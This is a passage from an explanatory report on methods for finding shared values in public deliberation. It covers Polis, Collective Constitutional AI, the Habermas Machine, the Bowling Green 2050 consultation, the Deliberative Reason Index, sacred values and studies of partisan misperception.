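Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each. Polis always sorts participants into two to five groups, so it will divide even a public that has no real camps. Of the 114 conversations with a reported number of groups, 85 had two. Where possible, Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes, and got the same number as Polis in 70 of 112 conversations. In most of the others, the recalculation gave more groups.

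The mismatch arises because Polis updates its groups while people are still voting and starts each calculation from the previous result. The published data contain only the final state, so Gelauff could not reproduce the reported groups. This doesn't mean the reported groups were wrong, and Gelauff doesn't argue that the recalculated ones were better. But a headline such as "the town has two camps" partly depends on how the software calculates groups, so organisers should repeat the analysis once voting has closed.

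The map has other weaknesses. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) explains that Polis fills in each missing vote with the average for that statement, so the map is partly based on votes that nobody cast. Polis also uses a statistical method not designed for yes-or-no data, and it can assign people to a group whose centre is far from their own position.

Agreement is common on Polis, so an organiser who finds that most statements won a majority has a typical result. Gelauff found that 81.7 per cent of statements with at least ten votes from people other than their author drew more agreement than disagreement. The order in which people see statements may contribute to this. Under the standard formula, a statement with ten "agree" votes gets 121 times the priority of an equally divisive one with ten "disagree" votes, so popular statements reach more people.

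Blair and colleagues propose scoring statements without fixed groups. To score a statement, their method takes every other statement in turn, divides people by whether they approve of it, and checks how well the scored statement does on both sides. It then averages the results over all these divisions. In one version, a statement scores highly if the people who approve of it disagree with each other about many other things. In tests on votes from French presidential elections and from Polis, the new measures were much less sensitive to missing votes than the Polis approach. But every statement counts equally in the average, so 50 statements about parking would outweigh two about abortion, and an organiser would still have to decide which divisions matter.

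### Rules for a chatbot and a machine that drafts agreement

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to write rules for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the trial in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They recruited 1,002 Americans, representative by age, gender, income and region, after screening out people unfamiliar with generative AI. The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275.

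Polis found two opinion groups. The median statement scored 0.70, and scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96. The researchers selected statements from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing rules. This put the cut-off at 0.723, the score a statement gets if about 85 per cent of each group agree. That is a demanding standard, but it came from matching the length of Anthropic's rules, not from a judgement about how much agreement is enough. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that there was no true reference point.

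About half of the ideas in the public's rules overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public's rules put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. A model trained on them showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's rules, and did equally well in tests of language and mathematics. But the researchers included each rule independently and left the model to resolve conflicts between them. Like people who rate every value card "very important", participants agreed on a list of principles without having to say which should take priority.

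*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. This is only partly fair, because the larger group could not pass a statement that the smaller one rejected. The objection is stronger for minorities that are too small or too scattered to form an opinion group. If 5 per cent of participants reject a statement and the software spreads them across both groups, each group can still reach 95 per cent agreement, and the statement will score about 0.90.

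*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) describes the "Habermas Machine", which writes new statements instead of selecting from existing ones. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several group statements, and the system predicts how each member would rank them and picks a winner. Members then criticise the winning statement, and the model revises it. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and group members' views moved closer together.

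A high rank for a drafted paragraph is harder to interpret than a vote on a single sentence, because two people can endorse the paragraph for different clauses. But vague drafting doesn't seem to explain the machine's success. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) reanalysed groups that began with both supporters and opponents, and found that highly ambiguous statements failed to win over opponents and made supporters less enthusiastic.

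### Bowling Green

In early 2025, Warren County, Kentucky, asked residents what its main city, Bowling Green, and the surrounding area should be like in 2050. The public report, *We Asked. You answered*, records 7,890 participants and 1,034,868 votes over 33 days. The participants made up about 5 per cent of the county's population, a much larger share than most consultations reach. A week before voting closed, Horowitz (2025) reported in *BG 2050* that residents had submitted about 5,500 statements and that moderators had cut them to nearly 3,500, mainly by removing repetition. The final number of statements after moderation was 3,940.

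The average participant voted on about 131 statements, only about 3 per cent of the final set. The average statement got about 260 votes. Two residents picked at random would have voted on few of the same statements, so the software had to infer most of the similarity between them.

Voting ran on Polis, and a separate AI tool, Sensemaker from Google's Jigsaw unit, summarised the results. Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents’ ideas* reports that Sensemaker took minutes to group the ideas by theme and measure agreement on them, which would have taken a team days or weeks. The head of the county government told the Bowling Green Daily News, in *What Could BG Be?*, that over 80 per cent of the feedback on redeveloping the riverfront was positive. As in the first example in this section, that figure alone doesn't show that every group was in favour. People working on the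 county's next land-use plan have since classified the ideas by how evenly support is spread across opinion groups, which is a better guide to shared ground.

Residents voted on ideas for the area, and about 100 volunteers in eight working groups reviewed the results and combined them with their own ideas. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) sets out nine priority initiatives, one of which includes developing the riverfront. It also lists seven shared values: destination worthy, dynamic, welcoming, family oriented, inclusive, innovative and thriving. The planners distilled these values, but a vote for a riverfront park doesn't show which value lies behind it. Few towns would reject most of the seven, and, as in Values of Solidarity, the list doesn't show which value should give way when two conflict.

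MIT Technology Review's *A small US city experiments with AI* (2025) argued that the real test would be whether the government acted on the results. The plan is a set of recommendations to the county's governing body, so including the riverfront is only a first step. The exercise has already inspired a national project called "We the People", started by Jigsaw and the Napolitan Institute, a polling organisation, according to WNKY's *What Could BG Be results spark national conversation, ‘We the People’ project*.

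### Combining whole value systems

Polis scores statements one at a time, so it doesn't show how a group ranks its values. Value-system aggregation is meant to combine many people's complete rankings into one. *Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) defines a value system as a set of values and a person's preferences among them. Each value also comes with judgements about actions, on a scale from −1 to 1. Under benevolence, for instance, helping at the scene of an accident might score 1 and failing to help −1.

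The only published method they knew of, by Lera-Leri and colleagues, looks for the value system closest to everyone's. A setting called *p* determines what "closest" means. At *p* = 1, the method minimises the total distance to all participants, which favours the majority. As *p* grows, large distances count for more. At infinity, only the distance to the worst-represented person matters.

In a simplified example, ten residents each give a number from 0 to 10 for how much weight security should have compared with tradition. Eight say 8 and two say 2.

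| Setting | What it minimises | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1 | Total distance | 8 |
| *p* = 2 | Total squared distance | 6.8 |
| *p* = infinity | Largest distance | 5 |

The first result ignores the two dissenters, while the last gives them as much influence as the other eight. Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest the first for a budget vote with high and representative turnout, and the last for decisions that matter enormously to a few people, such as replacing stairs with ramps. They say intermediate settings can balance the two but admit that choosing one is hard. That choice can't be settled by a formula, because it is a political decision about how much protection a minority should get. Nobody in the example chose 6.8 or 5, so a report should present these figures as compromises, not as values the residents share.

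The problem is worse when people mean different things by the same value. Abia Alonso and colleagues give the example of guns, where some people associate security with gun control and others with being able to defend themselves. Averaging their judgements could produce a version of security that nobody holds. One solution is to treat "public security" and "personal security" as separate values. Another is to group people by what they mean and report a separate result for each group.

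Even a fair compromise on values might lead to a decision that few people want. Abia Alonso and colleagues therefore propose judging a combined value system by the decisions it would lead to. In a participatory budget, for example, it should lead to roughly the same choice of projects as the residents' own value systems. The idea is promising, but they had not yet built such a method, and their paper reports no trial.

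### Choosing a definition of "shared"

These methods can give different answers about the same people because they define shared ground differently.

| Method | What counts as shared | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Q method | A statement that every viewpoint places in a similar position | Whether anyone cares about it; people who fit no viewpoint |
| Polis | A statement with a high product of agreement rates across groups | Minorities too small to form a group; how much people care |
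| Remesh | A statement whose lowest agreement rate in any group is high | Divisions within the groups the organisers chose |
| Blair and colleagues' measures | A statement with support from people who disagree on many others | Which of those disagreements matter most |
| Habermas Machine | A drafted text that members are likely to rank highly | Which part of the text each person endorses |
| Moral graph | A judgement by most readers that one value is wiser than another, which PageRank then turns into a ranking | Pairs of values that nobody compared |
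| Value-system aggregation | The value system closest to everyone's | Whether anyone actually holds it |

Q method suits disputes where organisers don't yet know the viewpoints and can spend an hour with each of a few dozen people. Polis suits concrete proposals put to a large public. If a decision must protect particular groups, such as residents without a car, the organisers should name those groups in advance and report the lowest agreement rate, since the software may never separate them from everyone else.

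Six people around a table don't need these calculations. In the imaginary meeting about the hospital, two of the three residents on each side ranked security first or second. The Polis formula would turn that into 3/5 × 3/5, or 0.36, because it adds 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator, which pulls fractions from such small groups towards one half. "Two out of three on each side" is more informative, and everyone at the table can check it.

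## Telling real agreement from agreement on words

All six residents in the imaginary meeting about the hospital would probably agree that the outcome should be fair. When a statement rules out very little, more people agree with it, but it also does less to settle a dispute. Bridging scores don't correct for this, because a vague statement can be popular in every opinion group even if each group understands it differently.

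### From "fairness" to a tax rule

Suppose the town can keep its emergency department if residents pay for it through a local tax. To keep the numbers small, imagine three households have to raise £1,500 between them. People could defend any of these rules as fair.

| Rule | Household on £20,000 | Household on £40,000 | Household on £90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same fee for everyone | £500 | £500 | £500 |
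| 1% of income | £200 | £400 | £900 |
| 2% of income above £27,500 | £0 | £250 | £1,250 |

Suppose that 30 of 100 residents favour the equal fee, 40 favour the flat percentage, and 30 want richer households to pay a higher percentage. Support falls as the statement becomes more precise.

| Statement | Residents who can endorse it |
|---|---|
| The tax should be fair | 100 |
| Richer households should pay more than poorer ones | 70 |
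| Richer households should pay a larger share of their income | 30 |
| Households should pay 2% of income above £27,500 | 30 at most |

The residents all agree only on the first row. Even the 30 who want a higher percentage from the rich may disagree about the threshold, or about whether a family with four children should pay less. The word alone rules out a few policies that nobody had proposed, such as taxing only people whose surname begins with M. A report on the meeting should therefore quote the most specific statement that both sides still support.

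The iCenter brings out some of this disagreement earlier by having separate cards for equality, equity and justice.

In a second project in Montréal, described by Mushkani, residents came up with 634 concepts related to fair public spaces, which were reduced to six criteria, including safety and inclusivity. Residents later compared pairs of AI-generated pictures on these criteria and chose "neutral" in 52 per cent of 2,100 comparisons. Some of the pictures looked alike, but neutral answers were also more common when a criterion depended on something the picture didn't show. The image generator sometimes added police to scenes that were meant to look safe, which changes what "safety" means for groups that the police treat differently. Mushkani recommends that cities keep a register of contested criteria instead of averaging out the disagreement.

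More detail does not always reduce agreement. For example, two residents with different theories of fairness may both want to exempt a pensioner who lives on £9,000 a year. People can agree on a principle, on a case, or only on which values should be considered, and each kind of agreement has a different use.

### Agreement on a principle for different reasons

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls asked how people with incompatible religions and moral philosophies could support the same basic institutions. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which everyone endorses the same principles of justice for moral reasons drawn from their own outlook.

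*Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (Dryzek and Niemeyer, 2006) quotes an example from Jeremy Waldron about religious toleration. A Christian may support toleration because each person is responsible to God for their own beliefs, and a secular follower of John Locke because force can't change what people believe. A Kantian may support it out of respect for autonomy, and a follower of John Stuart Mill because they value individuality and the free exchange of ideas.

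Such a consensus lets a group adopt a lasting rule without settling whose philosophy is right. Rawls contrasted it with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side accepts for convenience and may abandon when that side becomes stronger. In the hospital dispute, residents might agree that the health authority must publish its evidence before closing anything. One resident might support this rule because they value honesty, and another because they think people should have a say in decisions that affect them.

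Dryzek and Niemeyer mainly object that the list of supporters won't extend far. All four people in Waldron's example are liberals of some kind, and Rawls counts people as "reasonable" only if they accept basic liberal principles. This leaves out the people with whom agreement would be hardest to reach. Waldron also thinks the four routes lead to slightly different versions of toleration, which would call for different actions in the disputes toleration is supposed to resolve.

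### Agreement on a case without a principle

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described people who agree on what to do in a particular case but leave the underlying principle open. Some people want to protect an endangered species because they believe humans have duties to nature, while others hope it will yield a new medicine. They can support the same law without resolving that difference. Sunstein thought such agreements were especially useful for judges, who have to decide cases together despite holding different theories. They also show respect to the losing side, who can lose a decision without being told that their deepest convictions are wrong.

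In 2000, a citizens' jury of 12 people spent four days discussing the disputed future of the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through the rainforest in Queensland, Australia. *The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek, 2007) describes four viewpoints on the road.

| Viewpoint | Top priority | Does the road help the community? | Does it harm the environment? | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
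| Pragmatist | Community | No | No | Leave it as it is |
| Preservationist | Environment | No | Yes | Close it |
| Optimist | Community | Yes | No | Upgrade it |
| Propitiatist | Environment | Yes | Yes | Upgrade it |

Optimists and Propitiatists have different priorities, but both want to upgrade the road. Propitiatists want this because they think it could reduce the mud that washes off the road. Preservationists also put the environment first, as Propitiatists do, but the two groups disagree about what to do. A card sort would have shown shared ground between Preservationists and Propitiatists, but missed that Optimists and Propitiatists both want the upgrade.

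Such an agreement gives little guidance for the next case. If a study found that upgrading the road would increase the run-off, the Propitiatists would have reason to withdraw their support, and the Optimists might not. In a related objection to Sunstein, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that people can't always avoid theory. If someone else points out that their answer conflicts with a principle they rely on elsewhere, they need a reason to keep that answer.

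It is also unclear how often opponents can reach this kind of agreement. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre observed that ethicists who disagree about fundamental principles often agree on practical questions. But Dryzek and Niemeyer note that he had mainly Western ethicists in mind, whose differences are small compared with many political divisions.

### Accepting the other side's values as legitimate

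Dryzek and Niemeyer's proposal, meta-consensus, requires less agreement. In its most relevant form, people accept that the other side's values are legitimate but don't have to rank all the values in the same order. On the Bloomfield Track, no group objected to considering either the community or the environment. People can also reach meta-consensus on beliefs, by accepting that a disputed claim is credible enough to discuss, and on options, by agreeing on what the choice is. By the end, the jurors agreed that the choice was between closing the road and keeping it in some form.

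Members of a group with a meta-consensus can keep arguing without treating each other as stupid or wicked. They can also list options and considerations that both sides accept, which is often what a public body needs before it decides. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Northern Ireland, where people can accept that a British or an Irish identity rests on real history and experience without sharing that identity.

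The main objection is that some values don't deserve acceptance. The belief that one ethnic group should rule over another is a value, but the people who would be ruled have no duty to call it legitimate. Chantal Mouffe, a political theorist who otherwise welcomes conflict, also rejects differences that involve subordination. Dryzek and Niemeyer concede that people have to examine what a meta-consensus contains and how the group reached it, so meta-consensus can't replace a judgement about which values to admit.

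Extending mutual acceptance to beliefs is riskier. Niemeyer and Dryzek suggest that people could treat residents' accounts of harm from pollution as equally valid as epidemiological evidence that contradicts them. Those accounts deserve investigation, but factual beliefs can be wrong. If the driver or the nurse is wrong about whether more heart patients survive in a larger hospital, accepting each other's beliefs won't save any patients.

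### How the Deliberative Reason Index works

The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) measures whether people's choices fit their reasons consistently across a group. The more similar two people's considerations (the values and beliefs that bear on an issue), the more similar their policy preferences should be.

Before and after a discussion, participants privately rate about 20 to 40 statements and rank a handful of policy options. On the Bloomfield Track, one statement was that no development should be permitted in World Heritage areas, and the five options ranged from a surfaced road to closure. For every pair of participants, the analyst calculates how strongly their ratings correlate and how strongly their rankings correlate. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives the formula, which in simpler notation is

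DRI = 1 − (2/*n*) × Σ|*c* − *p*|.

Here *n* is the number of pairs, *c* is a pair's correlation on considerations, and *p* is its correlation on preferences. The index is 1 minus twice the average gap between the two correlations.

For example, Cara, whose values are close to Ben's, joins Ann and Ben from the card-sorting exercise. Their rankings of the four value cards stand in for the longer list of considerations and do not change. They also rank four options for the hospital. At first, Cara's ranking of the options is unlike Ben's because a misleading leaflet has confused her about what each option involves. After the discussion, her ranking is close to his.

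| Pair | Considerations | Preferences before | Gap before | Preferences after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Ann and Cara | −0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.4 |
| Ben and Cara | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The average gap falls from 0.6 to 0.13, so the index rises from −0.2 to 0.73. Yet the average correlation between group members' preferences drops from −0.13 to −0.33. They agree less about the hospital than before, but their disagreement now matches their values more closely.

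The index can fall as low as −3 if people with identical considerations rank the options in exactly opposite orders, although Flechtner gives its range as −1 to 1. Scores from real groups usually lie between 0 and 1. A small group can get a high score by chance. The software manual *deliberr* (Kreia Umbelino and Veri, 2026) describes a check that recalculates the index for 10,000 random rearrangements of the data and reports how often the result is at least as high as the group's actual score.

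People can get a high DRI score without respecting each other. Two enemies with opposite values and opposite preferences have no gap between the two correlations, so they score a perfect 1 even if each thinks the other's values are evil. The index also gives lower scores to groups that agree for different reasons. Optimists and Propitiatists both want to upgrade the road, but their considerations differ, which widens the gap. An organiser who hopes for an overlapping consensus or a practical deal should therefore not treat a low DRI as failure.

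### Results from real forums

Niemeyer and colleagues calculated the index for 19 forums on topics such as climate change, genome editing and a bridge. The index rose in 16 of them, and participants' scores increased by an average of 0.11. The table shows some of the results.

| Forum | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomfield Track | −0.07 | 0.49 |
| Uppsala, participants wrote their own rules and had mindfulness training | 0.43 | 0.67 |
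| Uppsala, organisers explained the rules | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Uppsala, survey only | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Australian genome editing jury | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Genome editing, survey only | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Australian Citizens' Parliament | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Valsamoggia, Italy | 0.36 | 0.31 |

The Bloomfield jurors had the largest gain. They already agreed on many considerations before they met, but their preferences didn't reflect this, which Niemeyer and colleagues blame on misleading claims by both environmental and development interests. In cases like this, a group may have more common ground than its positions suggest.

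Niemeyer and colleagues argue that conformity would usually lower the index, because people would adopt the group's preferred policy without adopting the reasons for it. They acknowledge that conformity would raise the index if people copied both the policy and the reasons. But pairs who still disagreed on both considerations and preferences also became more consistent, and everyone answered in private. The evidence is also limited because only two of the comparisons include people who took the survey without deliberating, and only 387 of the 722 forum participants provided usable answers.

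Groups did better when they worked out their own rules at the start, much as students did in Afsahi's voting game. Veri and Niemeyer (2025), in *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations*, added three Swiss forums and found a statistically significant rise in 14 of 22. Results were weak or negative in short forums that held a vote and did little to build the group beforehand. In Valsamoggia, an improvised vote turned participants into partisans. Results were also poor when people with a direct stake in the issue deliberated about a decision their forum could influence. This finding is discouraging for disputes like the one over the hospital, where nearly everyone has a stake, but it rests on very few cases. None of the forums combined a vote with thorough group building, so it is unclear whether the vote itself causes the weak or negative results.

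How a discussion sounds is a poor guide to whether people's reasons and choices have come closer together. Flechtner had groups of five AI agents, using late-2025 models such as GPT-5.1, discuss topics from 12 citizens' assemblies. Their discussions scored about as well as human ones for respect and justification (2.94 and 2.98 out of 4). But even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, their DRI rose by only about 0.03, compared with 0.10 for people. The agents also started with only about a third as much diversity of opinion as people did. Groups of like-minded people may have equally pleasant conversations without bridging any real difference.

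### Writing the survey automatically

The index can only reflect considerations in the survey. If a resident opposes the closure because she distrusts the health authority, and no statement mentions trust, her preference will look inconsistent with her reasons. Researchers usually look for missing considerations by interviewing people and reading a lot of news coverage, which takes a long time.

In the master's thesis *Automatic generation of DRI Statements*, Flechtner (2025) automated much of this work for a Swiss citizens' assembly on health costs. Software searched about 445,000 news articles for paragraphs on eight themes. It then gave GPT-4o the most relevant paragraphs from outlets across five political leanings, from left to right, and prompted it to write statements and policies. Experts cut the resulting 200 statements to 28 and the 25 policies to 8.

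Flechtner tested the method by using a smaller model to recreate a researcher's survey on food policy. By his own judgement, the software produced acceptable matches for 20 of the 41 original statements and 7 of the 8 policies. It did worst on very general statements, pessimistic ones and unusual opinions, such as the view that global warming could benefit food production. This is a serious weakness in a survey meant to reveal disagreement, because people with unpopular views are the least likely to find a statement that expresses their reasons. The software can produce a useful first draft, but organisers should still interview people from each side, especially those newspapers rarely quote.

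### Values that people refuse to trade

Some disputes may have no shared ground, because one or both sides refuse to weigh a value against anything else. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls such values sacred, whether or not they are religious. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against money or convenience, and a tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other.

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock and colleagues had people judge a hospital administrator who could save a boy's life with an expensive liver transplant or spend the money on other hospital needs. Participants condemned him if he thought about it for a long time, even if he then saved the boy. When he had to choose between two boys who needed the same liver, they thought better of him for taking his time. Just considering whether a life is worth the money can count as a betrayal. This may help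 explain why so many CHAT players accepted limits on care for dying patients. The stickers they saved went to other patients, so the choice looked more like a tragic trade-off between patients than a taboo trade-off between a patient and money.

In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues tested taboo trade-offs in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict by surveying 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Participants read about hypothetical peace deals in which their side gave up something many of them held sacred, such as land or the refugees' right of return. Some saw only this deal. Others saw it with an added material benefit, such as money, or with a symbolic concession in which the other side also gave up something it held sacred.

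Among people who treated the issue as sacred, the material benefit increased anger and support for violence, even though it made the deal economically better. The symbolic concession reduced both. The material benefit did not have this effect on people who didn't treat the issue as sacred. The deals were imaginary, so the study doesn't show how people would respond to a real treaty with real guarantees. It still gives strong reason not to look for compromise by asking opponents how much it would take to change their minds.

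People may also call a value sacred without having thought about its limits. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner found that people often relaxed an absolute rule after thinking of counterexamples, or when the chance of harm was very small. A facilitator can ask whether someone can imagine an exception, but should accept "no" as an answer.

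If both sides keep refusing, the organisers should report that the exercise found no shared ranking. People who consider abortion murder and people who consider a ban an assault on women's bodies may not even accept that the other side's value is legitimate in this case. They might still agree on a voting procedure or a truce. A truce is sometimes the best agreement available, though Rawls thought it too unstable to be the basis for a just society.

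### Three tests for a claim of shared values

Suppose a report says that both sides of the hospital dispute share the value of security. Organisers can test this claim with three questions. People should answer them privately and in writing, because otherwise someone may declare an agreement that the others don't share, as happened in Afsahi's groups.

The first test is to ask each person to describe a situation in which the hospital plan would make someone more or less secure. Different answers, such as the driver's ambulance and the nurse's practised heart team, don't rule out real agreement. The organisers should then ask each of them whether the other's example also counts as security. If both say yes, they share a broader idea of security than either first described. If the driver says the nurse's example is really about efficiency, they share little more than the word.

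In the second test, each side considers a case in which upholding the value would mean giving up something it wants. The driver could consider what he would want if good evidence showed that closing the department would save ten lives a year. The nurse could consider the opposite finding. Someone whose position would stay the same may distrust the evidence or care more about something else, such as the town's pride in its hospital. The organisers would learn more from either answer than from another round of ranking. When a value may be sacred, the case should set it against another serious value instead of money, and people should be free to refuse the question.

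The third test is to have each side rank the value against another value at stake in the dispute. For example, organisers can set security against equality by asking whether people would choose a plan that saves more lives overall but leaves residents without a car worse off. Ranking security against pleasure would be easier but wouldn't help, because pleasure isn't at stake. If most people on each side make the same choice, the organisers can report a shared priority in that situation. If the two sides choose differently, the report can say that both care about security and equality but disagree about which should take priority.

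## Whether the groups see each other differently afterwards

Before the meeting about the hospital, the driver assumed that the nurse cared mainly about the budget. Organisers often hope that participants will discover such mistakes and think better of the other side afterwards. For that to happen, opponents must overestimate how far their values differ, and seeing the real answers must make them less hostile. The first can be true without the second, because people may dislike each other for other reasons, or accept the correction and forget it within a week.

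### How much opposed groups overlap

Survey reports usually compare averages, which don't show how many people on each side gave the same answer. Suppose 100 supporters and 100 opponents of the closure rate the importance of security from 1 to 5.

| Rating of security | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 10 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 3.00 |
| Opponents | 5 | 10 | 35 | 25 | 25 | 3.55 |
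| Smaller of the two numbers | 5 | 10 | 35 | 20 | 10 | |

The averages differ by 0.55, or about half a standard deviation. The last row adds up to 80, so the groups overlap by 80 per cent. This means 80 of the supporters could each pair up with an opponent who gave the same rating.

Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, use *d*, the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations, to estimate how much the groups' answers overlap. If both sets of answers follow bell curves of equal width, the overlap is 92 per cent when *d* is 0.2, 80 per cent when it is 0.5, and 69 per cent when it is 0.8, which psychologists call a large effect.

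Hanel and his co-authors measured the overlap between groups in a survey of 86,272 people in 60 countries, comparing them by gender, age, education, income, country and religion on 22 measures, including Schwartz's ten values. The average overlap was 93 per cent, but this came from comparing groups such as men and women, or richer and poorer people, rather than political camps. They also used earlier data from 4,128 conservatives and 21,933 liberals who had rated five moral concerns, where the overlap ranged from 67 per cent for harm to 37 per cent for purity. In the 60-country survey, the two countries furthest apart on abortion, homosexuality and similar questions overlapped by only 6 per cent.

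Hanel and Wolf's *Leavers and Remainers After Brexit* compared people who had voted to leave the European Union with people who had voted to remain. Across three samples totalling 1,809 people, the average overlap between the two groups was about 90 per cent, but it was 51 per cent for prejudice against immigrants and 17 per cent for attitudes to Brexit itself. The average depends on what the researchers chose to measure. They included life satisfaction and the need to belong, on which there is little reason to expect the groups to differ much.

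Even when the overlap is high, two people on opposite sides may also be unlikely to agree. In the example, a randomly chosen supporter and opponent have a 24 per cent chance of giving security the same rating, compared with 26 per cent for two supporters. The high overlap shows that a person's side is a poor guide to how they rate security, because people on the same side differ so much.

### Small differences in values, large ones in politics

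Leavers and Remainers had similar values on average but were far apart on Brexit. One reason could be that small differences add up. Suppose two camps differ by 0.3 standard deviations on each of ten unrelated values, and so overlap by 88 per cent on each. If all ten differences push people towards the same side of a dispute, the camps differ by 0.95 standard deviations on the combined score, and the overlap falls to 64 per cent. Schwartz's values are related to each other, so the real figure would be different, but several small differences can still produce a clear division.

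Differences also tend to be larger at the extremes. In the example, 25 opponents but only 10 supporters gave security the top rating. If the people who care most are the ones who go to public meetings, the two sides will look much less alike there than in a survey. A referendum also makes the two sides look further apart because it offers only two options, so someone who leans slightly towards leaving casts the same vote as someone who has wanted to leave for decades.

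Hanel and colleagues count two groups as more similar than different if they overlap by more than 50 per cent and their medians are less than half the scale apart. This standard is generous, because with bell curves the overlap falls below 50 per cent only when *d* exceeds 1.35, far above the usual threshold for a large effect. The overlap figures are good evidence that opponents are not a different kind of person, but only weak evidence against values helping to explain the dispute, since Leavers on average rated security and tradition higher than Remainers did, and universalism lower.

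### Do people misjudge each other's values?

*Perceptions Matter* (Crompton, 2016) reports a polling company's survey of 1,000 people in the UK for the Common Cause Foundation, a British charity that promotes what it calls compassionate values. Participants filled in a values questionnaire for themselves, then again as they thought "a typical British person" would. Seventy-four per cent gave more importance to compassionate values, such as helpfulness and equality, than to selfish ones, such as wealth and public image. But 77 per cent thought the typical person was more selfish and less compassionate than participants' own answers showed on average. In a later survey in Greater Manchester, according to Policy@Manchester (2017), 85 per cent put compassionate values first, and people of all ages again underestimated how compassionate their neighbours were.

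Crompton's team gave participants a standard test for the tendency to flatter themselves and concluded that it didn't explain this gap. The larger problem for organisers is that the survey question was about a typical citizen, who may well be on the participant's own side. The result shows that people think too badly of strangers in general, but it doesn't show that they think especially badly of opponents.

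In *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA*, Fetchenhauer, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) had 494 Democrats and Republicans play a game for real money in September 2024, two months before the presidential election. The first player has $2.50 and can keep it or send it to the second player. If the first player sends it, the second player keeps the $2.50 and decides, at no cost, whether the first player gets $3.75 or nothing.

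| Second player | Share expected to return the favour | Share who did |
|---|---|---|
| Supporter of the same party | 68% | 92% |
| Supporter of the other party | 36% | 66% |

Fetchenhauer and his co-authors emphasise that participants were right to expect worse treatment from opponents than from their own side. But participants underestimated both groups, opponents by 30 percentage points and their own side by 24. Most of their error was therefore general pessimism, as in the British survey, and only a small part was specific to the other party.

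Many people may not have a settled opinion of their opponents. *Correcting misperceptions of opposing party won't reduce polarization, study finds* (2024) describes research by Sean Westwood and colleagues in which Americans' estimates of the other party's support for political violence and undemocratic practices varied greatly over time, much more than their other answers did. If these estimates are only guesses, correcting them may not change much else.

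### Showing people the real answers

Hanel, Maio and Manstead tested whether the way researchers present a comparison affects how people see another group. They showed 251 British people the values of British and Polish respondents, which overlapped by 88 per cent on average. Some saw overlapping curves, while others saw bar charts with a shortened axis, which makes small gaps look large. People who saw the curves thought the two nations had more similar values and would get along more easily, and they rated a typical Polish person more favourably.

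In a similar experiment by Hanel and Wolf, 206 people saw either curves or shortened bar charts comparing Leavers and Remainers. The curves again led people to see the camps as more similar and more able to get along. However, the type of chart made no significant difference to how favourably people rated those who had voted the other way, or to how motivated they were to have a discussion with them.

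Neither experiment had a group that saw no chart, so the bar charts with a shortened axis may have worsened attitudes, rather than the curves improving them. In the Polish experiment, bar charts with a full axis worked as well as the curves. Organisers who present a group's results should show the whole scale and the spread of answers on each side.

The largest comparison of ways to reduce hostility did have a control group. Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, chose 25 treatments from 252 proposals and tested them online with 32,059 Democrats and Republicans. They measured animosity on a scale from 0 to 100, combining how coldly people felt towards the other party with how they split 50 cents with one of its supporters. The control group averaged 68. Twenty-three treatments reduced animosity,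 and the average reduction across all 25 was 5 points. The table shows the four strongest treatments and some that are closer to a values exercise.

| What participants saw or did | Reduction in animosity, in points |
|---|---|
| Video of people with opposing views getting on well | 10.5 |
| Text saying most people in both parties are tired of polarisation | 10.2 |
| Text about a shared American identity | 9.2 |
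| Videos of sympathetic people talking about themselves | 9.0 |
| Text saying everyone shares the same moral foundations but applies them differently | 5.1 |
| Questions on eight policies, with feedback on how much the parties overlap | 3.4 |
| Chatbot quiz on where the parties stand, with corrections | 3.3 |
| Story of how an opponent's suffering led to their views | 2.1 |

Learning that the parties overlap reduced hostility, but only by about a sixth of a standard deviation. The text about shared moral foundations was about as effective as the average treatment. Meeting likeable opponents on video was about twice as effective, which suggests that organisers should give people time to tell their stories and not rely on a chart of shared values. However, the weak result in the last row shows that a story alone is not enough.

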